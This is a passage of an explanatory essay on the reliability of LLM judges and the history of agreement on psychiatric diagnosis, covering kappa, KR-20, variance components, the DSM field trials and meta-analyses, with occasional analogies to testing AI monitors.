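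These numbers are invented, but real scores can look similar. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high-school exam, three times each. Differences between essays and their topics accounted for 60.2% of the variance, differences in harshness between judges for 16.7%, disagreements between judges about particular essays and topics for 15.3%, and run-to-run noise for only 7.8%. With these proportions, two runs of one judge would correlate at 0.91, and two judges would have an absolute agreement of 0.60. Averaging five runs of one judge would raise absolute agreement to 0.64, while averaging one run from each of five judges would raise it to 0.88.

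Calibration can correct for a judge's average harshness or leniency. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the harshest judge averaged 219 points below the most lenient. Adjusting each judge's scores by its average deviation from the human scores, estimated from 100 essays, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. A constant correction like this cannot remove the judges' disagreements about particular essays.

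*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) adds the wording of the prompt as another facet, using simulated scores of students' written requests. Repeated runs of a single model and prompt had a median alpha of 0.93, but their reliability was only 0.74 when the choice of model and wording counted as error, even with differences in harshness ignored. Five runs raised it to 0.78. Four calls gave 0.84 with four wordings of the prompt and one model, and 0.88 with two wordings on each of two models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same theory to a wider set of choices, including temperature and scoring method.

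Averaging many scores doesn't always produce a reliable one. In Lin's depression study, absolute scores from a single configuration (one model, one wording and one answer format) had a reliability of 0.11. Averaging over 11 models, five wordings and three answer formats raised this only to 0.53, because stable differences between the people interviewed made up so little of the variation.

The estimates can also be very uncertain. Kishore had only three simulated models, and the 95% interval for the variance in their harshness ran from 0.02 to 4.14. An evaluator who will always use the same panel can treat it as fixed instead of generalizing to other models. In Kishore's largest single-run design, this raised the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is legitimate, but it applies only to that panel's judgments of the answers.

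### Why high reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy

A classical result sets an upper limit on how closely an unreliable score can follow the truth. Stanford AIMS Lab presents the model behind it, in which an observed score X is the sum of a "true score" T and a random error E. Despite its name, the true score is not the correct answer. It is the average score that a case would get if the same procedure were repeated endlessly. Reliability is then the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

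ρ = Var(T) / Var(X).

Let Y be the correct answer. Random error is unrelated to Y, so it adds to the spread of X without adding to the covariance between X and Y. It follows that

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √ρ.

A correlation can't exceed 1, so corr(X, Y) can't exceed √ρ. A judge with a reliability of 0.25 can't correlate with the truth at more than 0.5, however good its instructions are.

The limit is informative when reliability is low but almost uninformative when it is high. With a repeat-run reliability of 0.98, the actual correlation could be anywhere between −0.99 and 0.99, because it depends on corr(T, Y), which repeated runs don't measure. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, the mistake is part of T. A judge that scored answers entirely by their length could reach a reliability of 0.98 without assessing their quality.

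If the imaginary monitor from the discussion of kappa makes independent errors on two readings, its kappa is exactly the square of its correlation with the truth. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, its kappa is 0.07 and its correlation is 0.27. If the monitor instead repeated every error, its kappa would rise to 1, but its correlation would still be 0.27.

In Sunkavalli's data, a repeat-run reliability of 0.91 would allow a correlation of up to 0.95 with a perfectly reliable reference, but the judges' correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. Noise in the human scores may explain some of the gap, because the limit for an unreliable reference is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even if the human scores had a reliability of only 0.6, the limit would be about 0.74, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Sunkavalli concludes that "replication sharpens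 a biased estimate".

Using several judges gives a better test, because one judge's peculiar opinions then count as error. But errors that all the judges share still look like real differences between cases. Kishore simulated such an error by making the models give longer answers more credit than the human raters did. The models' combined scores reached a reliability of 0.93 and passed every conventional test of agreement with the human scores. The bias showed up only when Kishore checked whether the gap between AI and human scores grew with length. It grew by 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length.

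### How the choice of cases changes reliability

Reliability also depends on how much the cases differ. Suppose the judges in the invented example score more similar cases, so the variance between cases falls from 4 to 1 while the other variances stay the same. Absolute agreement between two judges drops from 0.67 to 0.33, although the judges are no worse. Psychologists call this range restriction. Kappa falls for the same reason when verdicts are yes-or-no and true cases are rare.

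An evaluator can therefore raise a coefficient by testing a judge on a mixture of blatant misconduct and harmless chat, and lower it by testing the judge on borderline transcripts. One protection is to report the standard error of measurement, which expresses the typical error in points:

SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − ρ).

In the example, the total variance is 6 for the varied cases and 3 for the uniform ones. The SEMs are √6 × √(1 − 0.67) and √3 × √(1 − 0.33) respectively, both 1.41 points. They match because the example assumes that the judges make errors of the same size on both sets, which may not hold if borderline cases are harder.

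### Zhu's test of three coefficients

Some reliability statistics require only one set of verdicts from one judge, with no reference labels. They are easy to calculate, so developers may use them as evidence that a judge works. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested three of these statistics by applying each to a judge's verdicts and then to error-free verdicts.

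Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer included a random subset of them. A missing claim was often replaced by a sentence on the same subject that did not make the claim, so the judge could not rely on topic alone. Zhu had built the answers and therefore knew the correct verdict on every claim in advance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether each claim was present. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on those answers were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient, since the judge marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present but only 0.1% of the present claims as missing.

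The best known of the three statistics is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. It measures whether answers that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. With K items, where p is the share of answers that satisfy a given item,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) over the items / variance of total scores).

KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels. A perfect judge would therefore score about as poorly as this one, so 0.522 shouldn't be read as the judge's reliability. KR-20 is calculated without comparing the judge's verdicts to another judge's or to the truth, so it can't separate the judge's errors from the effects of how the answers were built.

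Zhu acknowledges that the near-identical figures are partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which made the verdicts look more consistent and raised the coefficient. With only 13 questions left, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to 0.074.

Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence because they vary the answers and the error rate separately. Zhu held the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in the number of claims they contained. KR-20 was 0.01 in the most uniform set, where every answer had a 50% chance of containing each claim, and 0.68 in the most varied set, where that chance ranged from 10% to 90% between answers. KR-20 was also almost the same in a simulation with 10% errors (0.451) as in one with 20% errors and more varied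 answers (0.457).

The other two statistics concern pass-or-fail decisions, and both are easy to mistake for accuracy. Zhu tried pass marks from four to seven claims, and the judge's decisions matched the correct ones 90% to 96% of the time.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 0.90–0.96 | 1 |
| Dependability index | 0.52–0.74 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.75–0.88 | 0.75–0.85 |

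The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, so it is not a probability of deciding correctly. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a probability, but it treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how often the result would match the one from the whole pool. That is useful for designing an exam, but for a judge applying a fixed checklist, it counts the choice of claims as a source of error. At three of the four pass marks, Livingston–Lewis accuracy was higher for the imperfect judge than for the error-free labels.

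Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself needs either reference labels or a study that varies the judging conditions, for example by rewording the instructions. Repeating the same prompt is not enough. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the judge gave the same scores on both runs, which would produce a perfect coefficient whether or not the scores were right. Varying the conditions doesn't remove the effect of range restriction. Choi and colleagues use an item response model that varies the prompt, and they treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu criticizes this because reliability also depends on the samples being scored.

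Zhu's experiment used one judge and artificial answers that repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so the task was closer to spotting a sentence than to assessing an argument. Thirty answers had no usable verdicts, and counting all of their verdicts as errors would raise the error rate to 18.3%. Zhu also did not measure how much the judge's verdicts changed with the wording of its instructions, although the paper recommends measuring this.

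These limits affect the particular numbers more than the argument, which follows from what the formulas leave out. The same problem appears in Lin's depression study, where internal consistency was high (median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91) but did not track accuracy. Lin suggests that a model can spread one overall impression evenly across all the symptoms, whether right or wrong.

### Modeling the judges directly

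An alternative to a single coefficient is a statistical model that estimates each source of disagreement separately. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed one at the UK AI Security Institute for AI judges, which they call autograders. In one version, the model explains a score as

underlying score = overall average + grader + system being graded + question + grader-by-question.

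Estimated cut points turn the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10, so the step from 5 to 6 can be larger or smaller than the step from 9 to 10. But ordinary ICC calculations treat all steps as equal.

The grader term measures how harsh each grader is. The grader-by-question term shows whether graders disagree more about some questions than others. Researchers can also add a term for answer length, or a term for each pairing of grader and system to test whether an AI judge favours answers from its own model family. In the hierarchical version, each grader's harshness comes from a distribution for its group, human or AI. If a grader has few scores, the model uses data from the rest of the group to help estimate its harshness. Researchers can also compare the groups as well as individual graders.

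The method is Bayesian, so every estimate comes with a range of plausible values, including alpha, which researchers can calculate repeatedly from scores that the fitted model simulates. In one example, alpha was below zero, which looks like severe disagreement. When Dubois and colleagues removed the estimated differences in harshness, alpha rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better, but the humans had given higher scores throughout. Researchers could not have distinguished this from random scoring using alpha alone, and the remedy is different because they can correct a constant difference without replacing the judge.

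The paper uses only simulated data, so it shows how the method works but not how biased real judges are. The method also needs suitable data. To test for favouritism, the researchers had judges from two model families score answers from both families, and even then some of the ranges overlapped too much for a firm conclusion. A gap between human and AI scores counts as the AI's error only if the human scores are right. The model can estimate only the effects researchers include, so if they leave out answer length, a judge's preference for long answers may look like a real difference in quality.

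## Field studies of psychiatric diagnosis from 1962 to 2026

Psychiatrists were measuring how well they agree on diagnoses long before anyone used a language model as a judge. Over sixty years, they have compared diagnoses made by pairs of clinicians in one clinic, by audiences on both sides of the Atlantic watching the same films, and by a thousand doctors reading the same written cases. They have also tried to raise their agreement, and the results show how easily a change in study design can be mistaken for more reliable diagnosis.

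### Paired examinations in 1962

In the mid-1950s, advocates of psychoanalysis headed nearly every psychiatry department in the United States, and psychoanalysts generally thought little of conventional diagnosis. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history of an early set of diagnostic rules, reports that in the first studies of diagnosis, two psychiatrists agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance.

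In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients. The two psychiatrists chose the same specific diagnosis for 54% of the patients, significantly more than chance would explain and more than comparable studies had found.

When both psychiatrists said they were certain, agreement rose to 81%. This suggests that clinicians had some idea of which diagnoses a colleague would dispute, so a clinic could use psychiatrists' stated certainty to decide which patients need a second opinion.

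Two other results make the psychiatrists' agreement look stronger than it was. Each psychiatrist could also name an alternative diagnosis, and in 82% of such cases at least one of the first psychiatrist's two diagnoses matched one of the second's. But comparing two diagnoses with two others gives four chances of a match instead of one. The psychiatrists also rated depth of depression on a four-point scale, and 99% of their ratings were within one point of each other. Two people choosing points at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

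In a companion paper, Ward, Beck and colleagues examined 40 of the disagreements. They attributed 25 to the diagnostic system, whose categories were unclear or forced a choice between overlapping conditions, 13 to clinicians who had asked different questions or weighed the same symptoms differently, and two to patients who had given different accounts. These attributions are themselves judgments, and 40 cases are few, but they suggested that the remedy was to write better definitions.

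### The US-UK project and the 1974 re-analysis

Hospital statistics from the 1960s showed that American hospitals diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, which diagnosed more depression and mania. A joint research team, the US-UK Diagnostic Project, investigated whether the patients or the psychiatrists accounted for the difference.

Cooper and colleagues (1969) compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English mental hospital. The researchers diagnosed both groups independently of the hospitals. Diagnostic frequencies differed less between the two groups when the researchers made the diagnoses than when the hospitals did, so part of the official difference came from how hospital staff used the terms. The researchers concluded that the patients also differed to some extent.

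*Cross-National Study of Diagnosis of the Mental Disorders* (Gurland et al., 1969) found that staff in New York and London usually gave similar diagnoses to patients with similar symptoms. They differed on patients with a marked disturbance of mood and little disorganization, whom the New York staff tended to call schizophrenic and the London staff depressed or manic.

Kendell, Cooper and colleagues (1971), in *Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, showed videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. Because both groups saw the same patients, differences between patients could not explain differences in diagnosis. The two groups disagreed sharply about some patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists called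 depression and much of what they called mania, neurosis and personality disorder.

Researchers saw this difference only when they compared psychiatrists with different training. A study inside one New York hospital could easily have missed it, because two psychiatrists with the same broad idea of schizophrenia would agree with each other. Each patient they both labelled in the same unusual way would raise their kappa.

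Beck and colleagues had reported percentages, which do not correct for chance agreement. In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) calculated kappa, which does, for earlier studies. Their main results were 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders (which include depression and mania), according to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026). Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

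Some critics think Spitzer used kappa both to demonstrate a crisis in diagnosis and to argue that he could fix it. Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* makes this case, and adds that the researchers behind the early studies had not known what to make of their results. Spitzer did go on to lead the next revision of the manual. But kappa only corrects for agreement expected by chance, and the uncorrected percentages already showed that psychiatrists often disagreed.

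### Explicit criteria and DSM-III

The remedy had two parts. The first was explicit criteria, which specify which symptoms a patient must have, how many, and often for how long. DSM-5, for example, later listed 11 symptoms of alcohol use disorder and classified the disorder as mild with two or three symptoms, moderate with four or five, and severe with six or more. Such criteria reduce disagreement about what a label means, but two clinicians can still disagree about whether a patient has a given symptom.

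Structured interviews reduce differences in what interviewers ask. In the Schedule for Affective Disorders and Schizophrenia, published in 1978, every interviewer asks screening questions about the same disorders, whatever brought the patient in. If the patient says yes to a screening question, the interviewer asks about a fixed set of symptoms but may rephrase the questions. Other interviews prescribe the exact wording.

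Feighner and colleagues published an influential set of diagnostic criteria in 1972, and Spitzer, Endicott and Robins extended it in their Research Diagnostic Criteria later that decade. DSM-III, the third edition of the American manual, drew heavily on this work and made explicit criteria standard in 1980. It also ranked disorders, so a diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression ruled out a lower-ranked one such as generalized anxiety. This gave clinicians fewer chances to disagree about second and third diagnoses, but it also discarded information about patients with several problems.

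The evidence before DSM-III was mixed. In a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, which used separate interviews and explicit criteria, kappa was 0.82 for mania and 0.76 for anxiety, well above the 1974 figures. For schizophrenia it was 0.58, almost the same as it had been without explicit criteria.

The DSM-III field trials reported a high overall kappa of 0.72 for the main psychiatric disorders, but their design had weaknesses that tend to raise kappa. Clinicians could choose which patients to evaluate, and the organizers trusted them to report every result and to reach their diagnoses independently. Clinicians agree more often when they pick patients with clear symptoms or hear a colleague's opinion first.

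For a third of the patients, two clinicians rated a single interview that one of them conducted. Spitzer later reported an overall kappa of 0.66 for the patients whom two clinicians interviewed separately.

The samples were also too small to support figures for individual disorders. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, point out that many diagnoses had fewer than six patients and that the trials reported no confidence intervals. In one set of results, only three categories had 25 or more cases, and their kappas were 0.54, 0.59 and 0.65. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three cases or fewer.

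None of this shows that explicit criteria failed. The trials changed the criteria but had no comparison group using the old ones, so their results cannot show how much of the apparent improvement came from the criteria and how much from the choice of patients.

The DSM-IV trials of the 1990s did little to answer that question. Their main purpose was to see how the new criteria would change the number of people diagnosed. They used selected patients in specialist clinics and highly trained interviewers. When they did measure reliability, they often had two clinicians watch the same videotape.

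### How the DSM-5 trials worked

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes trials designed to measure how well two ordinary clinicians would agree about ordinary patients. At seven adult and four child centers, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of the patients had a second interview. The clinicians interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computerized symptom checklist. They received only training that any clinician could get once the manual was published.

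Rare disorders were the main statistical difficulty. The designers wanted each kappa to have a standard error below 0.1. For a disorder that affects 5% of patients, this would require about 28 people with the disorder, so a clinic would have to assess about 560 patients. No center could do that for several disorders in the months available.

The researchers used stratified sampling. Staff screened consecutive patients and sorted them into groups, one for each disorder under study at that center and one for everyone else. A patient who qualified for several groups went into the one for the rarest disorder. At the Houston center, for example, 47% of patients qualified for the post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) group, but only 18% were placed in it because many of the others also had a rarer condition. The researchers then aimed to draw about 50 patients at random from each group.

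A sample like this contains too many patients with rare disorders, which would distort kappa. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each group by its share of the clinic's patients, so the resulting kappas describe the clinic's normal mix of cases. Someone testing an AI monitor could likewise have two judges read extra transcripts from suspicious-looking groups, then weight the results by each group's share of ordinary traffic.

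To keep the two diagnoses independent, the researchers also assigned each patient at random to two clinicians who did not know the patient's earlier diagnoses, and whoever had screened a patient could not interview that patient. The clinicians entered their findings directly into a central database, so nobody could drop a bad result unnoticed.

### What the DSM-5 trials found

The trials produced usable kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children. No kappa reached 0.80, five were between 0.60 and 0.79, nine between 0.40 and 0.59, six between 0.20 and 0.39, and three below 0.20.

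PTSD was among the most reliable diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.67 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.75). Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, had a kappa of 0.78, and schizophrenia had 0.46. Major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, had a kappa of only 0.28 in adults (0.20 to 0.35) and the same in children. A proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression had a kappa of −0.004 in adults, which means that clinicians agreed about as often as they would by chance.

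Averages across centers hid large differences. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The disorder was about equally common at both centers, at 25% and 28% of patients, so the effect of prevalence on kappa cannot explain the gap. Kappa for mild neurocognitive disorder ranged from 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic to 0.18 in Los Angeles, and kappa for borderline personality disorder ranged from 0.75 in Toronto to 0.34 in Houston. Regier and colleagues advise caution with the pooled figures in these cases.

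Kraemer's formula converts the kappas into probabilities that a patient could use. The last two columns below give the chance that a second clinician makes the diagnosis, depending on whether the first one did.

| Diagnosis and center | Share of patients diagnosed | Kappa | Second diagnosis after a first | Second diagnosis after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, Houston | 42% | 0.69 | 82% | 13% |
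| Bipolar I, Mayo Clinic | 25% | 0.73 | 80% | 7% |
| Bipolar I, San Antonio | 28% | 0.27 | 47% | 20% |
| Alcohol use disorder, Houston | 29% | 0.40 | 57% | 17% |
| Major depression, Houston | 36% | 0.25 | 52% | 27% |
| Mixed anxiety and depression, Los Angeles | 10% | −0.04 | 6% | 10% |

At Houston, when patients already had a diagnosis of major depression, a second clinician confirmed it only slightly more than half the time. If these centers had been deployments of one AI judge, an average kappa would have been a poor estimate of the judge's reliability at any of them.

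Some of the differences probably came from the kinds of patients each center saw. Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new childhood diagnosis, had a kappa of 0.49 at the center that recruited mostly inpatients and 0.06 and 0.11 at two centers that recruited mostly outpatients. The disorder is partly defined by a persistently angry mood between outbursts. Hospital staff see children for days and tend to see more severe cases, so either the longer observation or the clearer symptoms could have raised agreement.

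Regier and colleagues offer another explanation for the low figures in adults, which is that many patients had several disorders at once. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder in a patient, and another thinks that PTSD covers all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three diagnoses, even though they may have noticed the same things. This explanation fits the Houston results, where clinicians agreed well on PTSD and poorly on depression, but the trials did not test it. AI judges that can attach several labels to one transcript could disagree in the same way unless their instructions say whether to report every violation or only the main one.

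*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial that accompanied the results, adds that major depression covers everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. It also notes that the clinicians had to make a diagnosis after a single interview, with very little information from relatives or records. A clinician who treats someone for months may reach a more stable diagnosis, but the trials did not measure this.

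The researchers could not meet the precision requirement for eight further diagnoses at any center. At one center, self-injury in children had a high kappa of 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.25 to 0.99, so the researchers set the estimate aside. Another center had enough children for a precise estimate, and its kappa was −0.03. The DSM-III trials reported no intervals, so their readers would have had no reason to doubt a kappa of 0.77.

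### Why the kappas fell

The figures that Boberg and colleagues collected seem to show reliability rising until 1980 and then collapsing.

| Diagnosis | Earlier studies, re-analysed in 1974 | Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | DSM-III trials, 1980 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mania or bipolar I | 0.41* | 0.82 | 0.83* | 0.56 |
| Depression | 0.41* | 0.55 | 0.83* | 0.28 |
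| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

\* One figure for all affective disorders together.

These results don't show that the criteria got worse. The criteria for major depression did not change between DSM-IV and DSM-5. For generalized anxiety disorder, the researchers applied the old and proposed criteria to the same patients and got similar kappas. The categories also differ in breadth, and merging diagnoses into a broad one such as "affective disorders" can raise kappa.

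Study designs also changed. *Psychiatric News* (2012) lists two features that may have inflated kappas in earlier trials. Some trials compared plainly ill patients with plainly well people, leaving out the doubtful cases where most errors occur, and some used expert raters. The DSM-5 trials sampled ordinary patients and used ordinary clinicians, so lower kappas were to be expected.

*Method Matters* (Chmielewski et al., 2015) isolated the effect of interviewing the patient again, using the same structured interview and DSM-IV criteria throughout. The mean kappa was 0.80 when a second clinician listened to a recording of the first interview, but 0.47 when a second clinician conducted a new one. Patients' own reports of their symptoms were highly stable between the two interviews, and changes in those reports were unrelated to changes in diagnosis, so real changes in the illness are unlikely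 to explain much of the gap.

A second clinician who listens to an interview can use only the answers that the interviewer obtained. If the interviewer never asked about hallucinations, neither clinician will record any, and the two will agree. The listener can also guess what the interviewer thought by noticing which answers the interviewer followed up. Both effects raise agreement without making the diagnosis any sounder. The same applies to a second AI judge that reads an existing audit transcript.

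The gap in agreement between separate and joint interviews varies. *The fear of being laughed at as additional diagnostic criterion* cites research on an earlier version of the structured interview. Kappa in separate interviews was 0.61 for current disorders and 0.68 for lifetime disorders, compared with 0.78 for inter-rater agreement. For the DSM-5 version, *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* reports that agreement was only slightly lower in separate interviews than in joint ones. Kappa for major depression in the separate interviews was at least 0.75, compared with 0.28 in the DSM-5 trials.

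Both studies used DSM-5 criteria, so the contrast between them suggests that a fixed set of questions can recover much of the agreement lost in ordinary interviews. But the patients and clinicians also differed, which may explain part of the gap. The nearest equivalent for AI audits would be to give every auditor model the same required questions.

Separate interviews have their own weaknesses, which *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* sets out. The patient's condition may change between interviews, which lowers agreement even if both clinicians are right. Patients may also remember their first answers and try to be consistent, which raises agreement, or deliberately answer differently. Samples are often small because every patient has to come back.

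### The quarrel over acceptable kappas

A year before the DSM-5 results appeared, Kraemer and other planners of the trials published their standards. They wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and that one between 0.6 and 0.8 would be cause for celebration. They accepted kappas as low as 0.2, and defended these standards by comparison with the rest of medicine.

Spitzer and colleagues objected in a letter to the same journal. The DSM-III trials had treated only kappas above 0.7 as good, and separate interviews in those trials had achieved 0.66 overall. In their view, this proved that clinicians in ordinary practice could reach 0.6, so anything lower was concerning. They also disputed the planners' medical comparison. One of its examples was a study of skin infections in children with kappas of 0.39 to 0.43, and that study's own researchers had called its reliability poor.

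The planners replied that the DSM-III figures were probably inflated, because clinicians had picked their own patients and nobody had enforced blinding. They also argued that an overall kappa means little when the kappas of individual disorders differ so much, and that standards should reflect the reliability of diagnoses that have proved useful in practice. They narrowed the dispute to kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, which they said might be acceptable for rare disorders.

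The planners were right about the DSM-III data, and Spitzer was right that common medical failings are a poor benchmark. But the later results do not fit the planners' defence of low kappas very well. Major depression was not rare at the four adult centers that studied it, where clinicians diagnosed it in 19% to 37% of patients. Generalized anxiety disorder had a kappa of 0.20 at a center where 20% of patients had the diagnosis. Clinicians agreed well on some rare disorders, including borderline personality disorder in Toronto (4% of patients, kappa 0.75) and binge eating disorder (5%, kappa 0.56).

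The planners also changed their wording. When the results came out, Regier and colleagues called kappas from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" rather than acceptable. They called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", although Spitzer and Fleiss had called none in that range satisfactory in 1974. Boberg and colleagues suspect that such changes in wording helped create the impression that psychiatry had largely solved its reliability problem.

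The labels can mislead. The editorial on the trials estimated that two-thirds of patients in a general practice would receive a reliable main diagnosis at their first visit, counting alcohol use disorder as reliable. That diagnosis had a kappa of 0.40, just enough to be labelled "good". Based on the Houston figures, a second clinician would confirm only about 57% of such diagnoses.

Neither side said what a clinician would do with the diagnosis, so no single cut-off could have settled their dispute. A 57% chance of confirmation may be enough to justify a follow-up appointment but far too low for a risky treatment. The right cut-off for an AI monitor likewise depends on whether its flags lead to a second reading or to the shutdown of a system.

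### Structured interviews in 2026

In May 2026 Xie and colleagues published a meta-analysis of structured interviews that researchers had given twice to the same people. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports that they pooled 46 studies with 8,146 participants and found an overall kappa of 0.69. Kappa was 0.72 for substance use disorders and 0.65 for other mental disorders. It was 0.74 for bipolar disorders and 0.55 for psychoses outside the mood disorders.

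The results give some support to Spitzer's claim that 0.6 is achievable. But they come from structured interviews, which follow a fixed form that most clinicians don't use in daily work, so they don't show that ordinary interviews would reach 0.6.

About 93% of the variation between the estimates came from real differences between studies rather than from chance. Neither small samples nor the time between interviews explained this variation, but for substance use disorders, differences in diagnostic criteria explained part of it. A clinic that adopts a structured interview therefore can't assume it will match the average of 0.69.

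Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, found a similar spread in 93 studies of agreement between clinicians. Mean kappas ranged from 0.60 for PTSD to 0.73 for obsessive-compulsive disorder, again with large differences between studies. PTSD was the least reliable diagnosis in this meta-analysis but one of the most reliable in the DSM-5 trials, which tested it in two hospitals for military veterans. The ranking of disorders by reliability therefore seems to depend on where the studies are done.

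### Why a kappa of 0.65 is not 65% agreement

News coverage of the work by Xie and colleagues shows how easily readers misunderstand kappa. Gizmodo's *'Gold Standard' for Mental Health Diagnosis May Leave Patients Miscategorized, Study Finds* misreported the kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders as meaning that repeat interviews matched the original about 65% of the time, and described the 0.55 for psychoses as basically 50/50.

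For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a kappa of 0.65 means agreement well above 65%. If half the people receive the diagnosis at each interview, chance agreement is 50% and actual agreement is 82.5%. If one in ten do, chance agreement is 82% and actual agreement is about 94%. Agreement of 65% would require a far lower kappa. For major depression at Houston, a kappa of 0.25 and a prevalence of 36% imply that the two clinicians agreed on about 65% of patients.

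*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* compared two interviews with each of 60 people. The two interviews agreed about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder for 78.3% of people, with a kappa of 0.56, and about possible psychotic disorder for 90%, with a kappa of 0.80.

The relationship between the two measures also varies. *Reliability of ADDIS for diagnoses of substance use disorders* describes 30 people who were each interviewed twice and classified as having no disorder, harmful use or dependence. For each of four kinds of substance, the two interviews gave 28 of the 30 people the same classification.

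| Substance | Agreement | Kappa | People with the same positive diagnosis twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabinoids | 93% | 0.87 | 10 |
| Alcohol | 93% | 0.72 | 25 |
| Volatile solvents | 93% | 0.47 | 1 |
| Hallucinogens | 93% | 0.31 | 0 |

For hallucinogens, all 28 people who got the same result in both interviews had no diagnosis. No one received the same positive diagnosis twice, although one person was diagnosed with harmful use in one interview and dependence in the other.

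Specialists make mistakes with kappa too. The editorial on the DSM-5 trials used the example of a disorder that affects 10% of patients to explain the statistic to clinicians. It says that if two colleagues agree 85% of the time, kappa is 0.46. But if each colleague diagnoses 10% of patients, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is about 0.17. A kappa of 0.46 would require agreement on about 90% of patients.

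### A thousand doctors and nine written cases

Kappa is closer to percent agreement when raters choose among many labels, because raters then seldom match by chance. Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries two written cases each, drawn at random from a set of nine, and asked them to choose diagnoses from 30 disorders. After the researchers grouped closely related diagnoses, chance agreement was 13% and actual agreement was about 55%, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48.

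The 55% is almost the same as the 54% that Beck and colleagues found in 1962, but the studies differ too much to show that reliability has stayed the same. The psychiatrists in the 1962 study examined real patients separately and used a different list of diagnoses. Boberg and colleagues gave everyone identical information, which should have made agreement easier.

The average would have been considerably higher with fewer difficult cases. Almost all doctors recognized the case of bipolar disorder (94%) and the case of obsessive-compulsive disorder (92%). But the study also included four cases from the schizophrenia spectrum, partly because earlier work had found them difficult. One of these split the doctors between obsessive-compulsive disorder (41%) and schizophrenia (37%), and another between personality disorder (45%) and schizophrenia (43%). Going by the published percentages, two doctors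 would agree about 32% of the time on the four schizophrenia-spectrum cases and about 72% of the time on the other five.

These splits look more like competing interpretations than random error. The researchers think that many doctors fixed on a prominent symptom, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to signs of psychosis, which take priority under the international classification they were using. Alpha did not differ significantly between qualified psychiatrists (0.50) and trainees (0.45), or between doctors with under five years of practice and those with fifteen or more.

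The doctors volunteered through professional networks, so they may have had more interest in diagnosis than most of their colleagues. They were also not told to work through the official criteria one by one. The low alpha therefore shows that doctors often disagree when they diagnose in their own way, but not how well they would agree if they applied the criteria strictly.

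## Why reliable diagnoses did not settle validity

Even if all the doctors in the study by Boberg and colleagues had agreed on the diagnosis in every case, their agreement would not have shown that the diagnoses correspond to distinct illnesses. The doctors might only have learned the same rules. The psychiatrists who rebuilt American diagnosis in the 1970s knew this, but they disagreed about whether agreement or outside evidence should come first.

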